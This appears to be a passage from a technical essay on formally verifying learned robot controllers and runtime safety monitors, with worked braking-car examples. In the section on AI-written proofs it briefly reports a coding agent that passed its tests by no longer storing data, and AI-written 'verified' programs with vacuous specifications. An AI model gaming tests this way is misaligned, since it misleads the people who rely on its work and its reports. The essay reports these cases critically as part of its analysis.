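They apply the method to three small systems. One is an 84-gram iron ball that an electromagnet holds in the air across a 7 mm gap. This system has three state variables, and its controller has a single layer of 80 neurons. The controller's last operation is a function whose output can't exceed the permitted voltage, so the voltage limit needs no separate proof. The other two systems are an inverted pendulum, whose controller has a layer of 50 neurons, and a standard three-variable model of chaotic motion.

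Hu and colleagues treat the equations of motion as unknown and recover them from data, using 50 measurements for the ball. This only partly removes the need for a hand-written environment model, because a person still has to list the mathematical terms that might appear in the equations. The data then determine the coefficients. If the list omits a term that matters, the proof does not apply to the real machine. For the pendulum, the measurements also contain bounded errors, so the certificate has to hold for every set of coefficients consistent with the data.

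A different kind of certificate shows that any two runs of the closed loop move closer together. If one of them is a planned flight path, a drone that starts off the path will converge to it. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a controller for a drone with ten state variables alongside a second network that defines the distance between two states. Each network has two layers of 32 neurons. The certificate establishes that

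distance after t seconds ≤ e^(−0.1t) × distance at the start,

so the distance halves about every seven seconds.

To prove this, they need to show that a ten-by-ten matrix has a certain property at every state in a region. They compute a lower and an upper bound for each of its 100 entries. Checking every combination of those bounds would take more than 10³⁰ tests, but an older theorem reduces the number to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The bounds also depend on how they write the condition. In a small example with two algebraically equivalent expressions, the bounds are −5.75 to 1.5 for one and −5 to 0 for the other. The proof needs a value that is never positive, and only the second expression's bounds show that.

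Training and certification took 644 seconds on a desktop computer, and the certified region covers tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. The certificate applies only while the drone stays inside that region, but Harapanahalli and colleagues haven't proved that it stays there, and some simulated flights left the region and came back. They also assume that the controller corrects continuously and place no limit on the commands it may give. They have proved that the drone converges to its path under these conditions, which is weaker than proving that it never enters an unsafe state.

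### Repairing a controller that fails its proof

Verification often fails, and the usual response is to retrain the network. Retraining can introduce new faults elsewhere, and the cycle of training and checking is not guaranteed to end. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only the decisions that cause the failure. The name comes from chip design, where an engineering change order alters a small part of a finished circuit.

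Those decisions may come well before the accident. For example, half a second after the car accelerated with a gap of 52 m, it could no longer avoid the obstacle, so a repair has to change the decision to accelerate.

ReachECO first computes the reachable set step by step. If part of the set reaches an unsafe state, the program looks for another action from there that keeps every possible successor safe. If it finds none, it goes back one step and searches again, looking one step further ahead. When it can show that no action would help, it records those states as lost so that later searches avoid them. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same situation, so a constraint solver looks for one consistent set of changes that stays close to the original controller. The program then repeats the verification from the earliest step the changes affect.

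This works because Kresse and colleagues use controllers that round their inputs to a limited number of levels, which divides the state space into cells with a single action in each. The controller still learns those actions by trial and error, but once trained it is a logic circuit. The verifier can read off the exact action for a cell instead of bounding many neurons, and a patch can change one cell without changing a single bit of the circuit's output elsewhere.

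They prove that the procedure always stops, and that any controller it returns with a certificate is safe in the model. It can stop with the answer "unknown". If it searches every available action, it finds a repair whenever its bounds are tight enough to confirm one.

The first of their three benchmarks is cruise control behind a car that travels at constant speed. The starting set covers about 96% of the states in which the gap is under 100 m and shrinking but braking can still prevent a collision. All five trained controllers failed verification before repair. After repair, all five reached a fixed point, so they never hit the car in front, however long they drive. Verification and repair took 19 seconds on average when the program was given only the definition of a collision, and two seconds when it was also given the states in which a collision is unavoidable. For comparison, Kresse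 and colleagues alternately fine-tuned and verified conventional ReLU networks until they passed, which took 1,760 seconds on average even with those states supplied. The repaired controllers also scored higher on the measure used in training, averaging 3,861, up from 2,434 before repair.

In the second benchmark, a spacecraft approaches a docking point. No tool in the 2025 closed-loop competition could verify the benchmark's whole starting region. Kresse and colleagues certified three controllers of their own from a larger region, following each for more than 850 steps until it docked. Certification took 15 to 65 minutes per controller. One controller needed no changes, and another needed changes to five cells. The third, which had been unsafe in about a quarter of sampled runs, needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

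The third benchmark is a car that steers around two obstacles. It completed 1,000 sampled runs without a failure, yet the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the car then passed verification. The sampled runs almost never reached some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the tests missed a rare fault or the bounds were too loose to show that the original controller was safe.

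These results contradict the claim that only engineered control can be guaranteed. The proof for the repaired cruise controllers has the same form as the one for the hand-written obstacle-avoidance rule, and it also has no time limit. The results also weaken the argument that any change to a learned controller invalidates the earlier analysis, since ReachECO changes only a few cells. However, the cruise-control proof depends on a very simple model in which the car in front never brakes.

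### The size of the controllers

The controllers in this research are small, and so are the systems they control.

| Source | System | State variables | Neurons in the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Levitated iron ball | 3 | 80 |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Wheeled vehicle (benchmark) | 4 | 500 |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Cruise control (benchmark) | 6 | 100 |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Drone | 10 | 64 |
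| Shen and Chou | Drone | 12 | 128 |

These networks have about 400 to 6,000 weights, or connections between neurons. Many of the newest robots run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. OpenVLA, an open model of this kind from 2024, has about seven billion weights, more than a million times as many as any network in the table. Nobody has verified a model of that size in closed loop. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that current methods don't extend to the very large networks in many real applications. Manganaris and colleagues suggest that the complexity that makes modern robot controllers capable also limits confidence in them.

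Verification gets harder with more inputs and state variables, as well as with more weights. The drone controller that Harapanahalli and colleagues certified takes ten numbers as input, whereas a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528. The number of tests in their matrix check doubles with every added state variable, from about a million for 20 variables to about a trillion for 40. Splitting the input range scales similarly, since cutting each of ten inputs in half already produces 1,024 pieces.

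Cameras also make the environment model much harder to write. The drone's model has to predict how position, speed and tilt change, but the model for a robot that steers by camera also has to predict every image the camera might produce from each position, in any light and with any objects in view. The image classifiers in the verification competition avoid this difficulty because each question concerns small changes to one given picture. Even with a perfect verifier for seven-billion-weight networks, someone would have to describe which images can occur.

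### How the gap might close

Verification researchers reply that most of the networks that are hard to verify weren't designed to be verified. Shen and Chou make the size of the reachable set part of training. Their software calculates how a small change in each weight would change the set's size, so the optimiser can reduce both the robot's errors and the looseness of the bounds. In their tests on the drone and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, networks trained this way performed almost as well as ordinary ones and had much tighter reachable sets. Harapanahalli and colleagues go further and build the proof condition into the training objective, so a score of zero certifies that the condition holds.

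Researchers can also choose a type of network that is easier to check, such as the circuits that Kresse and colleagues repair, just as engineers do when they pick a linear feedback law. In earlier work, such circuits performed about as well as conventional networks on difficult simulated tasks, including controlling a humanoid. This suggests that a network can be verifiable without losing much ability, although the certified examples so far involve only much simpler machines.

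Faster computation helps verification handle more state variables. Shen and Chou bounded the motion of six linked drones, with 72 state variables in all, in 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for one drone. The computed range of positions was on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled range. This test covered how bounds spread through the physics, and it doesn't show that a neural controller for all six drones could be certified as quickly. The bounds were looser for a ten-joint arm with 40 state variables. In one direction, the sampled range of its hand was 0.48 units, while the certified range was 0.84, or 0.74 after splitting the starting set into 512 pieces.

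Some gaps remain even in this more favourable setting. Shen and Chou list long time horizons and contact between objects as unsolved problems, and most robot arms are built to handle objects. Their block-pushing robot relies on a learned model of how the block moves, so its guarantees hold for that model. They suggest adding a statistical estimate of the model's error, which would make the guarantees probabilistic. Kresse and colleagues say the most important challenge ahead is scaling to systems with more state variables.

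A more modest approach is to verify only the lower layers of a robot's control system. Even if a large model chooses where the robot goes, the small controller that carries out the movements may be close to the size that current tools can handle. A proof about the small controller could establish that a drone stays within 20 cm of its commanded path. It would not establish that the path is safe, since the large model could still command a path through a wall.

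## The case that the method of production settles little

Hand-written and trained controllers have ended up with guarantees of the same form, in both cases without a time limit. That suggests a third view, on which it settles little whether people wrote a controller or a computer trained it. The argument has four steps:

1. A guarantee is a statement about the closed loop, namely which states the robot can reach from its permitted starting states.
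2. The controller enters that statement only as a function from states to actions. If two controllers compute the same function, any guarantee that holds for one holds for the other.
3. The specification and the environment model come from outside, whichever way the controller came about.
4. So neither writing a controller nor training it makes it safe, or fit to act without supervision.

Mitsch writes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that guarantees about autonomous systems "are not properties of a neural network in isolation", because they depend on how the network interacts with its surroundings. The same is true of hand-written code. The equation that brings the cart to rest on its rail throws the cart off the end if the computer evaluates the equation only once a second.

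The corridor robot illustrates the second step. Its network computes relu(−x/2) − relu(x/2), which equals −x/2 for every x, a formula an engineer could have written by hand. Nobody could tell from the robot's movements which program was running, and the proof that the robot never touches the walls covers both.

The third step uses the braking car again, but now wind and slopes can change its acceleration by up to 1 m/s² either way. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* includes such a disturbance in its model of a braking car. At 20 m/s, the braking distance rises from 40 m to 50 m, and the gap needed to accelerate safely rises from 54.35 m to about 68 m. A controller that accelerates when the gap is 60 m is therefore safe in the old model and unsafe in the new one, whether it was hand-coded or learned.

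### One proof for many controllers

The best technical support for this view is VerSAILLE, a method for verifying neural networks. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces the method, which divides the proof into a part about the physics and a part about the controller.

An engineer first handles the physics by describing a control envelope and proving in KeYmaera X that the robot stays safe whichever permitted actions it takes. The proof supplies an invariant. The tool ModelPlex then converts the envelope into an ordinary arithmetic formula that links a state to the actions permitted there. The only remaining step is to check that the actual controller's action satisfies the formula in every state inside the invariant.

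If the claim is true, the closed loop stays safe indefinitely. Every permitted action keeps the robot inside the invariant, so the induction from the car example applies.

The theorem covers any controller, neural network or not, that can be described by a formula relating inputs to outputs, provided the formula allows at least one output for every input. Teuber and colleagues show that such a formula exists for all the common kinds of feed-forward network. A ReLU neuron, for example, can be written as two cases, like an if-statement.

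In the braking example, let a be the acceleration that the controller picks for the next half second, anywhere from −5 to 2 m/s². At speeds above 2.5 m/s, where the car can't come to a halt partway through a period, the formula is

gap − v²/10 > (a + 5)(4v + a)/40.

The left side is the car's margin over its braking distance, and the right side is how much of that margin the action uses. At 20 m/s this gives the same figures as before, 10 m for coasting and 14.35 m for full acceleration. Full braking uses none of it, so the envelope permits full braking everywhere inside the invariant.

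A hand-written controller could accelerate at 2 m/s² if the margin is larger than 7(4v + 2)/40 and otherwise brake at 5 m/s². The check takes two lines. When the car accelerates, the condition in the if-statement is the formula with a = 2, and when it brakes, the formula holds anyway.

A neural network needs more work. Here is one with two neurons, for a car moving at 20 m/s:

a = −5 + 0.5 relu(gap − 40) − 0.5 relu(gap − 54)

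The network brakes fully at a gap of 40 m, eases off as the gap grows, and accelerates fully from 54 m. It fails the check at every gap from 50 to 54.35 m, although this behavior looks sensible. At 52 m, for example, it accelerates at 1 m/s², which uses up 12.15 m of margin when the car has only 12 m. The car then hits the obstacle at about 1.2 m/s, even if it brakes fully from the next decision on.

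Stretching the ramp by a metre repairs it:

a = −5 + (7/15) relu(gap − 40) − (7/15) relu(gap − 55)

On the ramp, a + 5 is 7/15 of the margin and 4v + a is at most 82, so the action uses at most 96% of the margin. Beyond the ramp, the margin is at least 15 m and the car uses 14.35 m of it. The repaired network therefore satisfies the formula at every gap above 40 m, and showing this required no new proof about how cars move.

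A real network also receives the speed as an input, so the check has to cover all combinations of speed and gap. The formula squares the speed, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues wrote a second program, Mosaic, to handle the squared term. It encloses the curved boundary between straight lines, divides the inputs into tiles, and passes each tile to a standard verifier. Some of the counterexamples the verifier returns exist only because of the straight-line approximation, so Mosaic rechecks them against the exact formula. Each recheck takes little computation because it covers a region where no neuron switches between its two cases, which makes the whole network a single linear function.

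They tested this on a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. A network with four layers of 64 neurons chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and a simulation that passed through one of the faulty regions ended in a crash. They then trained the network further in two rounds, starting about 13% of the runs inside the faulty regions. The retrained network was safe except at gaps below 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 100, where an emergency brake could take over. Checking it took about two minutes and covered unlimited time. On the original network, the best of four conventional closed-loop tools took almost 12 minutes to prove safety for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009% of the states.

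This weakens the objection that retraining makes earlier evidence worthless. The envelope proof doesn't refer to the weights, so developers only have to repeat the check. (Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, with mixed results.)

The method requires somebody to find an envelope and prove it safe, which for some robots is the hardest part. A safe network can also fail the check by doing something the envelope forbids. And the controller's guarantee depends on the envelope's assumptions, in this case that the car in front never changes speed.

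### A limit that applies to every controller

Writing every controller by hand does not, in general, avoid these difficulties. A robot is a hybrid system, in which a program's step-by-step decisions interact with continuous motion, and no algorithm can determine for every hybrid system whether it can reach an unsafe state.

Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, located this limit. They start from systems in which each quantity changes at a rate within a fixed range, such as a water level that rises by 1 to 3 cm per second while a valve is open. An algorithm can solve the problem if the system obeys two restrictions, set out in the full version of 1998. The system must never compare two quantities that change at different rates, and whenever a quantity's range of rates changes, the system must reset that quantity to a fresh value. Dropping either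 restriction makes the problem undecidable. It is undecidable even for a system of ordinary clocks plus one stopwatch that the program can pause.

They prove this by building such systems to imitate a simple computer with two counters. Each system reaches a certain state exactly when the computer's program halts. An algorithm that could always predict whether such a system reaches that state could therefore predict whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do.

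A car breaks the second restriction, because its speed doesn't jump to a new value when the driver moves from the accelerator to the brake. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models (Full Version)* (2020) cites a proof that the problem stays undecidable even for "robust" systems, where any run close enough to a possible run is also possible. The result therefore doesn't depend on infinitely exact measurements, which no machine has. The paper also shows that for some fairly simple hybrid systems with random timing, no algorithm can even approximate the probability of reaching a given state.

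Developers can still prove a particular robot safe, as the obstacle-avoidance theorem shows. But no method of proof will work on every robot, so developers have to combine manual effort with automation that sometimes fails, as Fulton and Platzer put it. Hand-coding still helps, because people can pick a structure with a known proof.

Teuber and colleagues show that once an envelope and its invariant exist, checking a ReLU network against them is decidable, however large the network is. But there is no general algorithm for the proof about the physics, and engineers face that proof before they decide what kind of controller to use.

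### Controllers that are neither clearly written nor clearly learned

If the method of production settled the matter, it should be possible to sort controllers by it. Several kinds resist sorting.

| Controller | What chose the actions | Can a person read it? | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-statement | A person | Yes | The condition in the code |
| Collision-avoidance table | A computer, using a model that people wrote | One entry at a time | Every entry |
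| Trained logic circuit | Trial and error | Hardly | The exact action in each cell |
| Program by a coding agent | A trained language model | Yes | The code |
| Neural network | Training | No | Bounds over ranges of inputs |

The table for ACAS X counts as engineered, although nobody chose its entries individually and nobody can trace half a trillion of them to requirements. A verifier can determine exactly what actions the circuits that Kresse and colleagues repaired will take, even though those circuits came from trial and error.

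In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (2021), the German occupational-safety specialists Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues sort machines differently, by whether proven methods can assess the strategy on which a safety decision depends. Two of their examples fall in the same class. One is conventional software that combines three sensors' images and stops a machine if anything enters a danger zone. The other is a trained decision tree that detects faulty sensors in a die-casting plant and no longer learns in service. They also warn that a decision tree can be too complex for traditional assessment even though every branch is open to inspection.

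Code written by language models is the hardest case to classify, because a learned system produces it but people can read it. In *ModuLoop* (Yoon, Lee and Sim, 2026), a language model writes low-level code to calibrate a camera and a robot arm, runs it with debugging probes inserted, and corrects it. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026) uses one model to write the controller and another to improve it against a suite of tests. The robot then runs the code without either model. Chen (2025), in *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees*, has the model write in a special language of robot skills, and a compiler returns errors until the program passes. Passing shows that the program is correct by the compiler's rules, but a guarantee about the closed loop would also need a model of how the robot moves.

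### Proofs written by AI

AI systems now write both software and proofs about it, on a scale that was recently out of reach. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) puts the total length of Claude's proofs at 180 million lines. By comparison, the programs in two earlier benchmarks for AI-written verified code averaged 19 lines, according to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026).

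Some of these proofs are designed not to depend on where a program came from. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program at the level of processor instructions. At that level, the same method can handle handwritten machine code and the output of many compilers and languages, and nobody has to trust the compiler. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, reports that an AI agent from the company Harmonic proved that a faster version of an arithmetic library is equivalent to the original. This applies the second step of the argument, so anything already proved about the original's results also holds for the faster version.

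These projects concern programs, not robots, so proving that a library never reads outside its memory doesn't involve brakes or obstacles. An AI-written controller would still need an envelope. With one, the theorem behind VerSAILLE would apply if the code were proved to satisfy the theorem's formula.

A more awkward problem is that an AI system may prove the wrong thing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, where an "ensures" clause states what a result must satisfy. The study rebuilt a published method with an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, and ran it on 164 small programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but about 95% of those had no ensures clause, and only 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification. For the programs without an ensures clause, the verifier had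 confirmed that they terminated and contained no internal errors, but not that they solved the problem. The published method relied on test cases rather than ensures clauses, so the fault lies more in calling these programs "verified" than in the model.

A program can meet its specification and still be wrong if the specification is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program meant to return the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires a result of zero or more, a program that always returns 0 passes. In their own system, every verified program refers to a specification, but 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed its tests.

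This casts doubt on the third step of the argument, that the specification comes from outside, which is true only if somebody keeps it outside. Yu and Martins (2026), in *Diversifying to Verify*, have a language model write the specification too, but they check it against examples and freeze it before any code exists, so later stages may change only the code or the proof. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) has people supervise the whole process, from the description of an algorithm to the verified program. For a robot, a person would at least have to read the specification and agree that it rules out the collisions that matter.

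### What the origin still affects

Critics can accept that two controllers with the same behaviour have the same guarantees and still think the argument misses the point, because hand-coding and training seldom produce the same behaviour. Even when they do, the guarantees may be much harder to prove for one controller than for the other.

Yu and Martins measured how much the difficulty of verification can vary between programs that do the same task. For each of 73 small tasks, they had a language model write four programs, using arrays or lists and loops or recursion. All the programs passed their tests. Even after two rounds of repairs to the proofs, the verifier could prove only 154 of the 292 programs correct, but it proved at least one version correct for 49 of the tasks. Programs meant to do the same thing can therefore differ widely in how easy they are to verify. Since a language model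 wrote all of them, the differences came from how the programs were built. This supports the critics on how much effort verification can take, but it supports their opponents on the cause. The form of a controller matters, and both people and machines can produce a form that is easy to verify.

The likely errors differ as well. People mismatch units and omit checks, as the bug studies found. Mattiuzzo and colleagues point out that a learning system can instead learn a strategy its developers didn't want. Good results can make such a fault hard to notice. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship and found that it performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input range, where it was vulnerable to unlikely gusts. A proof that covers every state excludes both kinds of error, so the difference matters most to people who have no proof and must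 decide what to test.

When engineers investigate an accident, the readability of the control system also matters more than its authorship. The driverless-car company nuTonomy used machine learning for many things, but not to decide what the car ought to do. In an account from the World Economic Forum (2017), its chief operating officer explains that engineers want to go back and ask whether the car did the right thing, and if not, why. He found this "very easy" with rules in formal logic. A coding agent's program may also offer a good deal of explanation, unlike a huge table, which offers little.

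The objection about untested situations is harder to answer. The braking rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved is safe for any values of braking, acceleration and control period, whereas Teuber and colleagues had to fix those values before checking a network. They also had to limit the check to the range of speeds and distances the network had trained on, because they could not expect it to behave well elsewhere. Their guarantee therefore does not cover a car that leaves that range. Written rules also have limits, but these come from the model's assumptions rather than from gaps in the training data.

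### In principle and at acceptable cost

Much of the disagreement comes from using "can be guaranteed" in two senses. One sense is that a proof is possible in principle. This is true of any frozen controller that is actually safe inside a proved envelope, provided its formula is of a kind that algorithms can decide, as it is for ReLU networks of any size. In this sense, engineered control is not the only kind that can be guaranteed.

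Verification can still be impractical. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 neurons, and a decision procedure is of no practical use if it would run for longer than the robot lasts. Verifying hand-written software has mainly required expert labour.

AI-written proofs reduce the expert hours needed to verify readable code, whether a person or a coding agent wrote it. They don't by themselves stop the number of cases to check from growing with the size of a neural network. A developer who needs a guarantee may therefore do best to have an AI system learn a task and then express what it learned as a short program. This is an option for braking and for following another car, but nobody has shown that a program short enough to verify could fold laundry from camera images.

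## The case for a separate safety monitor

While the robot runs, a safety monitor checks each action the controller proposes in the robot's current state and replaces it if it is unsafe, so the monitor doesn't have to cover every state in advance. Supporters of this fourth view argue that the main controller then needs no guarantee of its own, as long as the monitor and the fallback controller are simple enough to verify.

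The faulty two-neuron network for the braking car failed its check against the control envelope because it uses too much margin at gaps between 50 and 54.35 m. It could still drive the car with a monitor, which would apply the same formula on the road and brake at those gaps. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it still holds after retraining and even for a controller that keeps learning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the main advantages of a monitor, but warns that some confidence in the main controller is still needed.

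### A capable controller and a simple backup

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which has a capable but unverified main controller, a simple backup controller, and a rule for switching between them. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to Lui Sha's 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. The main flight controller is complex and highly optimised, and a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

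The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed, which may be well before anything has visibly gone wrong. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines a set of recoverable states. If the robot is in this set, the backup keeps it there forever, so the set is an invariant of the backup.

For the braking car, the backup is full braking, and a state is recoverable if the gap is larger than the braking distance. In the earlier counterexample, the car was moving at 20 m/s with a gap of 52 m when it accelerated, and by the next decision it could no longer stop in time. A monitor that checked only the present state would allow this, since the gap was 12 m longer than the braking distance when the car began to accelerate. The monitor therefore has to predict the state that the requested action would lead to, and here it rejects the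 request and brakes.

The recoverable states of a more complicated robot are difficult to find. Engineers can compute them beforehand, or have the monitor simulate the backup from each new state. Simulation works better for complicated machines but is more sensitive to model errors, especially over long manoeuvres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats knowledge of the recoverable states as the main constraint on a good switching rule.

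*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the backup controller does not have to be verified in advance if the monitor checks its plans at runtime. If the backup fails to produce a new safe plan, the robot can follow the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues used this method to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks, which sometimes gave unsafe commands.

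Since 2014, F-16s have carried a safety monitor that can overrule the pilot, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and saved him. The main controller in this case was a person, whose behavior nobody could have verified, and the monitor worked without that verification.

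### A barrier-function filter for the car

Simplex either accepts an action or hands control to the backup, which can make a robot jerk back and forth between the two. A barrier-function filter changes the requested action by as little as it can. It uses a function h that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. For the car, h is the margin over the braking distance:

h = gap − v²/(2B)

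The filter lets h shrink, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how fast the car may use up its margin. With α = 1 per second, h can fall by at most about 63% in a second, so it can approach zero but never become negative.

To turn this into a limit on the acceleration a, note that the gap shrinks at rate v and that v²/(2B) changes at rate va/B. Therefore

dh/dt = −v − va/B.

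Putting this into the requirement and solving for a gives

a ≤ B(αh/v − 1).

Suppose v = 20 m/s, B = 5 m/s² and α = 1, and the main controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². The table compares the filter with the Simplex rule.

| Gap | Margin h | Filter's limit | Filter's output | Simplex output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 30 m | 2.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 | 2 m/s² |
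| 52 m | 12 m | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² | −5 m/s² |
| 44 m | 4 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² | −5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The filter starts to reduce the request at 68 m, well before Simplex does, but it brakes gently at first. As long as h isn't negative, it never requires more than 5 m/s² of braking, which the car can always deliver. Hobbs and colleagues require this of any such filter, because a rule can't keep anyone safe if the brakes can't satisfy it.

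The calculation assumes that the filter corrects the acceleration continuously. With a control period of half a second, a bad choice of α can cause a crash. If a designer sets α = 3 to make the filter less cautious, it permits an acceleration of 1 m/s² at a gap of 48 m. Half a second later, the gap is 37.9 m, but the car needs 42 m to stop. With α = 1, the filter would have required braking at 3 m/s², and the car would have used only about half its margin before the next decision.

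### A safety net for following waypoints

In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues built a monitor for an autonomous off-road vehicle that the US Army was testing. The vehicle has to reach a series of waypoints, each with a required position, a required heading and a speed limit. Its existing controller was slow and didn't always follow complex paths accurately, so the team trained a neural network with hidden layers of 96, 32 and 16 neurons to replace it.

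In this model, a state is safe if the vehicle can still reach the next waypoint within a set error. The model describes the vehicle by its speed and the centres of its tightest left and right turns. In these terms, a state is safe if the vehicle isn't facing backwards and each centre stays out of a forbidden zone. Earlier formulas in ordinary coordinates were so large that software spent hours trying to simplify them.

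They proved two theorems in KeYmaera X, first that a safe action keeps the vehicle in a safe state, and second that every safe state short of the waypoint has a safe action available. Without the second theorem, the monitor might reject every option and have nothing to replace them with. The proof took several months and was, as far as they knew, the largest safety proof completed in that program. ModelPlex then turned it into a short list of inequalities that a computer can check almost instantly.

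The network reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints in a simple simulation, where the safety net also worked. The real vehicle responded less quickly and accurately than the simulated one, so Kopylov and colleagues retrained the network in a better simulator. Army evaluators then found that it kept closer to the path than the old controller, though it sometimes accelerated too hard. But the proof for the safety net still assumed instant steering. They call the safety net "not yet applicable to the real vehicle", so the network drove that vehicle without the guarantee.

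Even a working net would do only part of the task. The theorems don't cover obstacles, so another program has to choose waypoints with a clear path between them.

### Training with a filter and running without one

A filter can also help train the network it monitors. In *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), a barrier-function filter corrects a neural network's actions during reinforcement learning. The network loses reward for each correction, and loses more for larger ones. The aim is for the network to learn to propose safe actions, so that the robot can run without the filter.

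Yang and colleagues first tested this on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They ran each version in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with the filter running | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, the network trained with the filter alone did worse than a network with no safety training. The filter had kept its bad proposals from being carried out, so training did little to discourage them. Adding the filter to training with the safety reward raised success without a filter by less than one percentage point, so the reward accounts for nearly all of that success. The filter's advantage was larger when Yang and colleagues randomly disturbed the point's motion (91.7%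 against 87.6%), and the filter also prevented accidents during training.

They then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran it without the filter. It steered around obstacles even when its commands would have sent it into them, and it climbed stairs with 30 cm steps, where a robot without the safety training caught its feet. They left the filter out because noisy sensor readings can make it unreliable and a humanoid has little computing time to spare.

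Removing the filter also removes the guarantee. Yang and colleagues prove a bound for a point whose velocity the filter sets directly, in small time steps:

h after k steps ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ × h at the start − an error term

Here Δt is the length of a step, αΔt can't exceed 1, and the error term vanishes as the steps get shorter. The bound depends on the filter enforcing its condition at every step. A network trained alongside the filter may fail to do this on its own, and 7.3% of runs without the filter failed. Without the filter, the network's safety is supported by a good test record but not by the bound.

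One way to restore a guarantee is to freeze the network and prove that its actions always satisfy the barrier condition, as Teuber and colleagues did for car following. But the largest network they verified had 270 hidden neurons, and the G1's has 896. The obstacle barrier also treats the robot as a moving disc, so even a successful proof wouldn't show that the robot stays upright.

### What the monitor has to see

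The braking filter requires a measurement of the gap. In a driverless car, that measurement comes from cameras and other sensors, and neural networks usually interpret their data. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the filter calculates a safe acceleration as if the road were empty. Jackson and colleagues therefore argue that Simplex protects the wrong part of a car, because perception is more complicated and error-prone than control.

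Giving the monitor its own simple perception doesn't solve this. One argument is that a conventional monitor can't be verifiable, step in only when necessary, and also prevent collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. For example, falling snow reflects some of the pulses from a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. A monitor that brakes if 10% of the pulses come back early will brake for snowflakes, while one that waits for 90% will drive into a motorcycle. Telling snow from motorcycles takes the kind of complicated software that the monitor was supposed to avoid.

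The proposed remedy, certified control, relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. With each action, the main controller has to submit a certificate, a selection of sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose among them but can't invent any.

To continue straight ahead, the controller submits a certificate to the monitor, made up of lidar points from across the lane. Each point is evidence that the laser's path was clear up to that distance. The monitor checks that no point is nearer than the car's stopping distance, that the points span the lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough. The controller may leave out points it classifies as snow. If it wrongly leaves out the points from a fallen branch, the gap they leave is too large and the monitor rejects the certificate.

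Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted the certificate when there was confetti and rejected it when they made the controller ignore the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller. They proved by hand that the monitor's code performs the checks correctly. They also used an automatic solver to show, for up to 100 points, that a valid certificate rules out any nearby obstacle that is both wider and taller than the permitted spaces.

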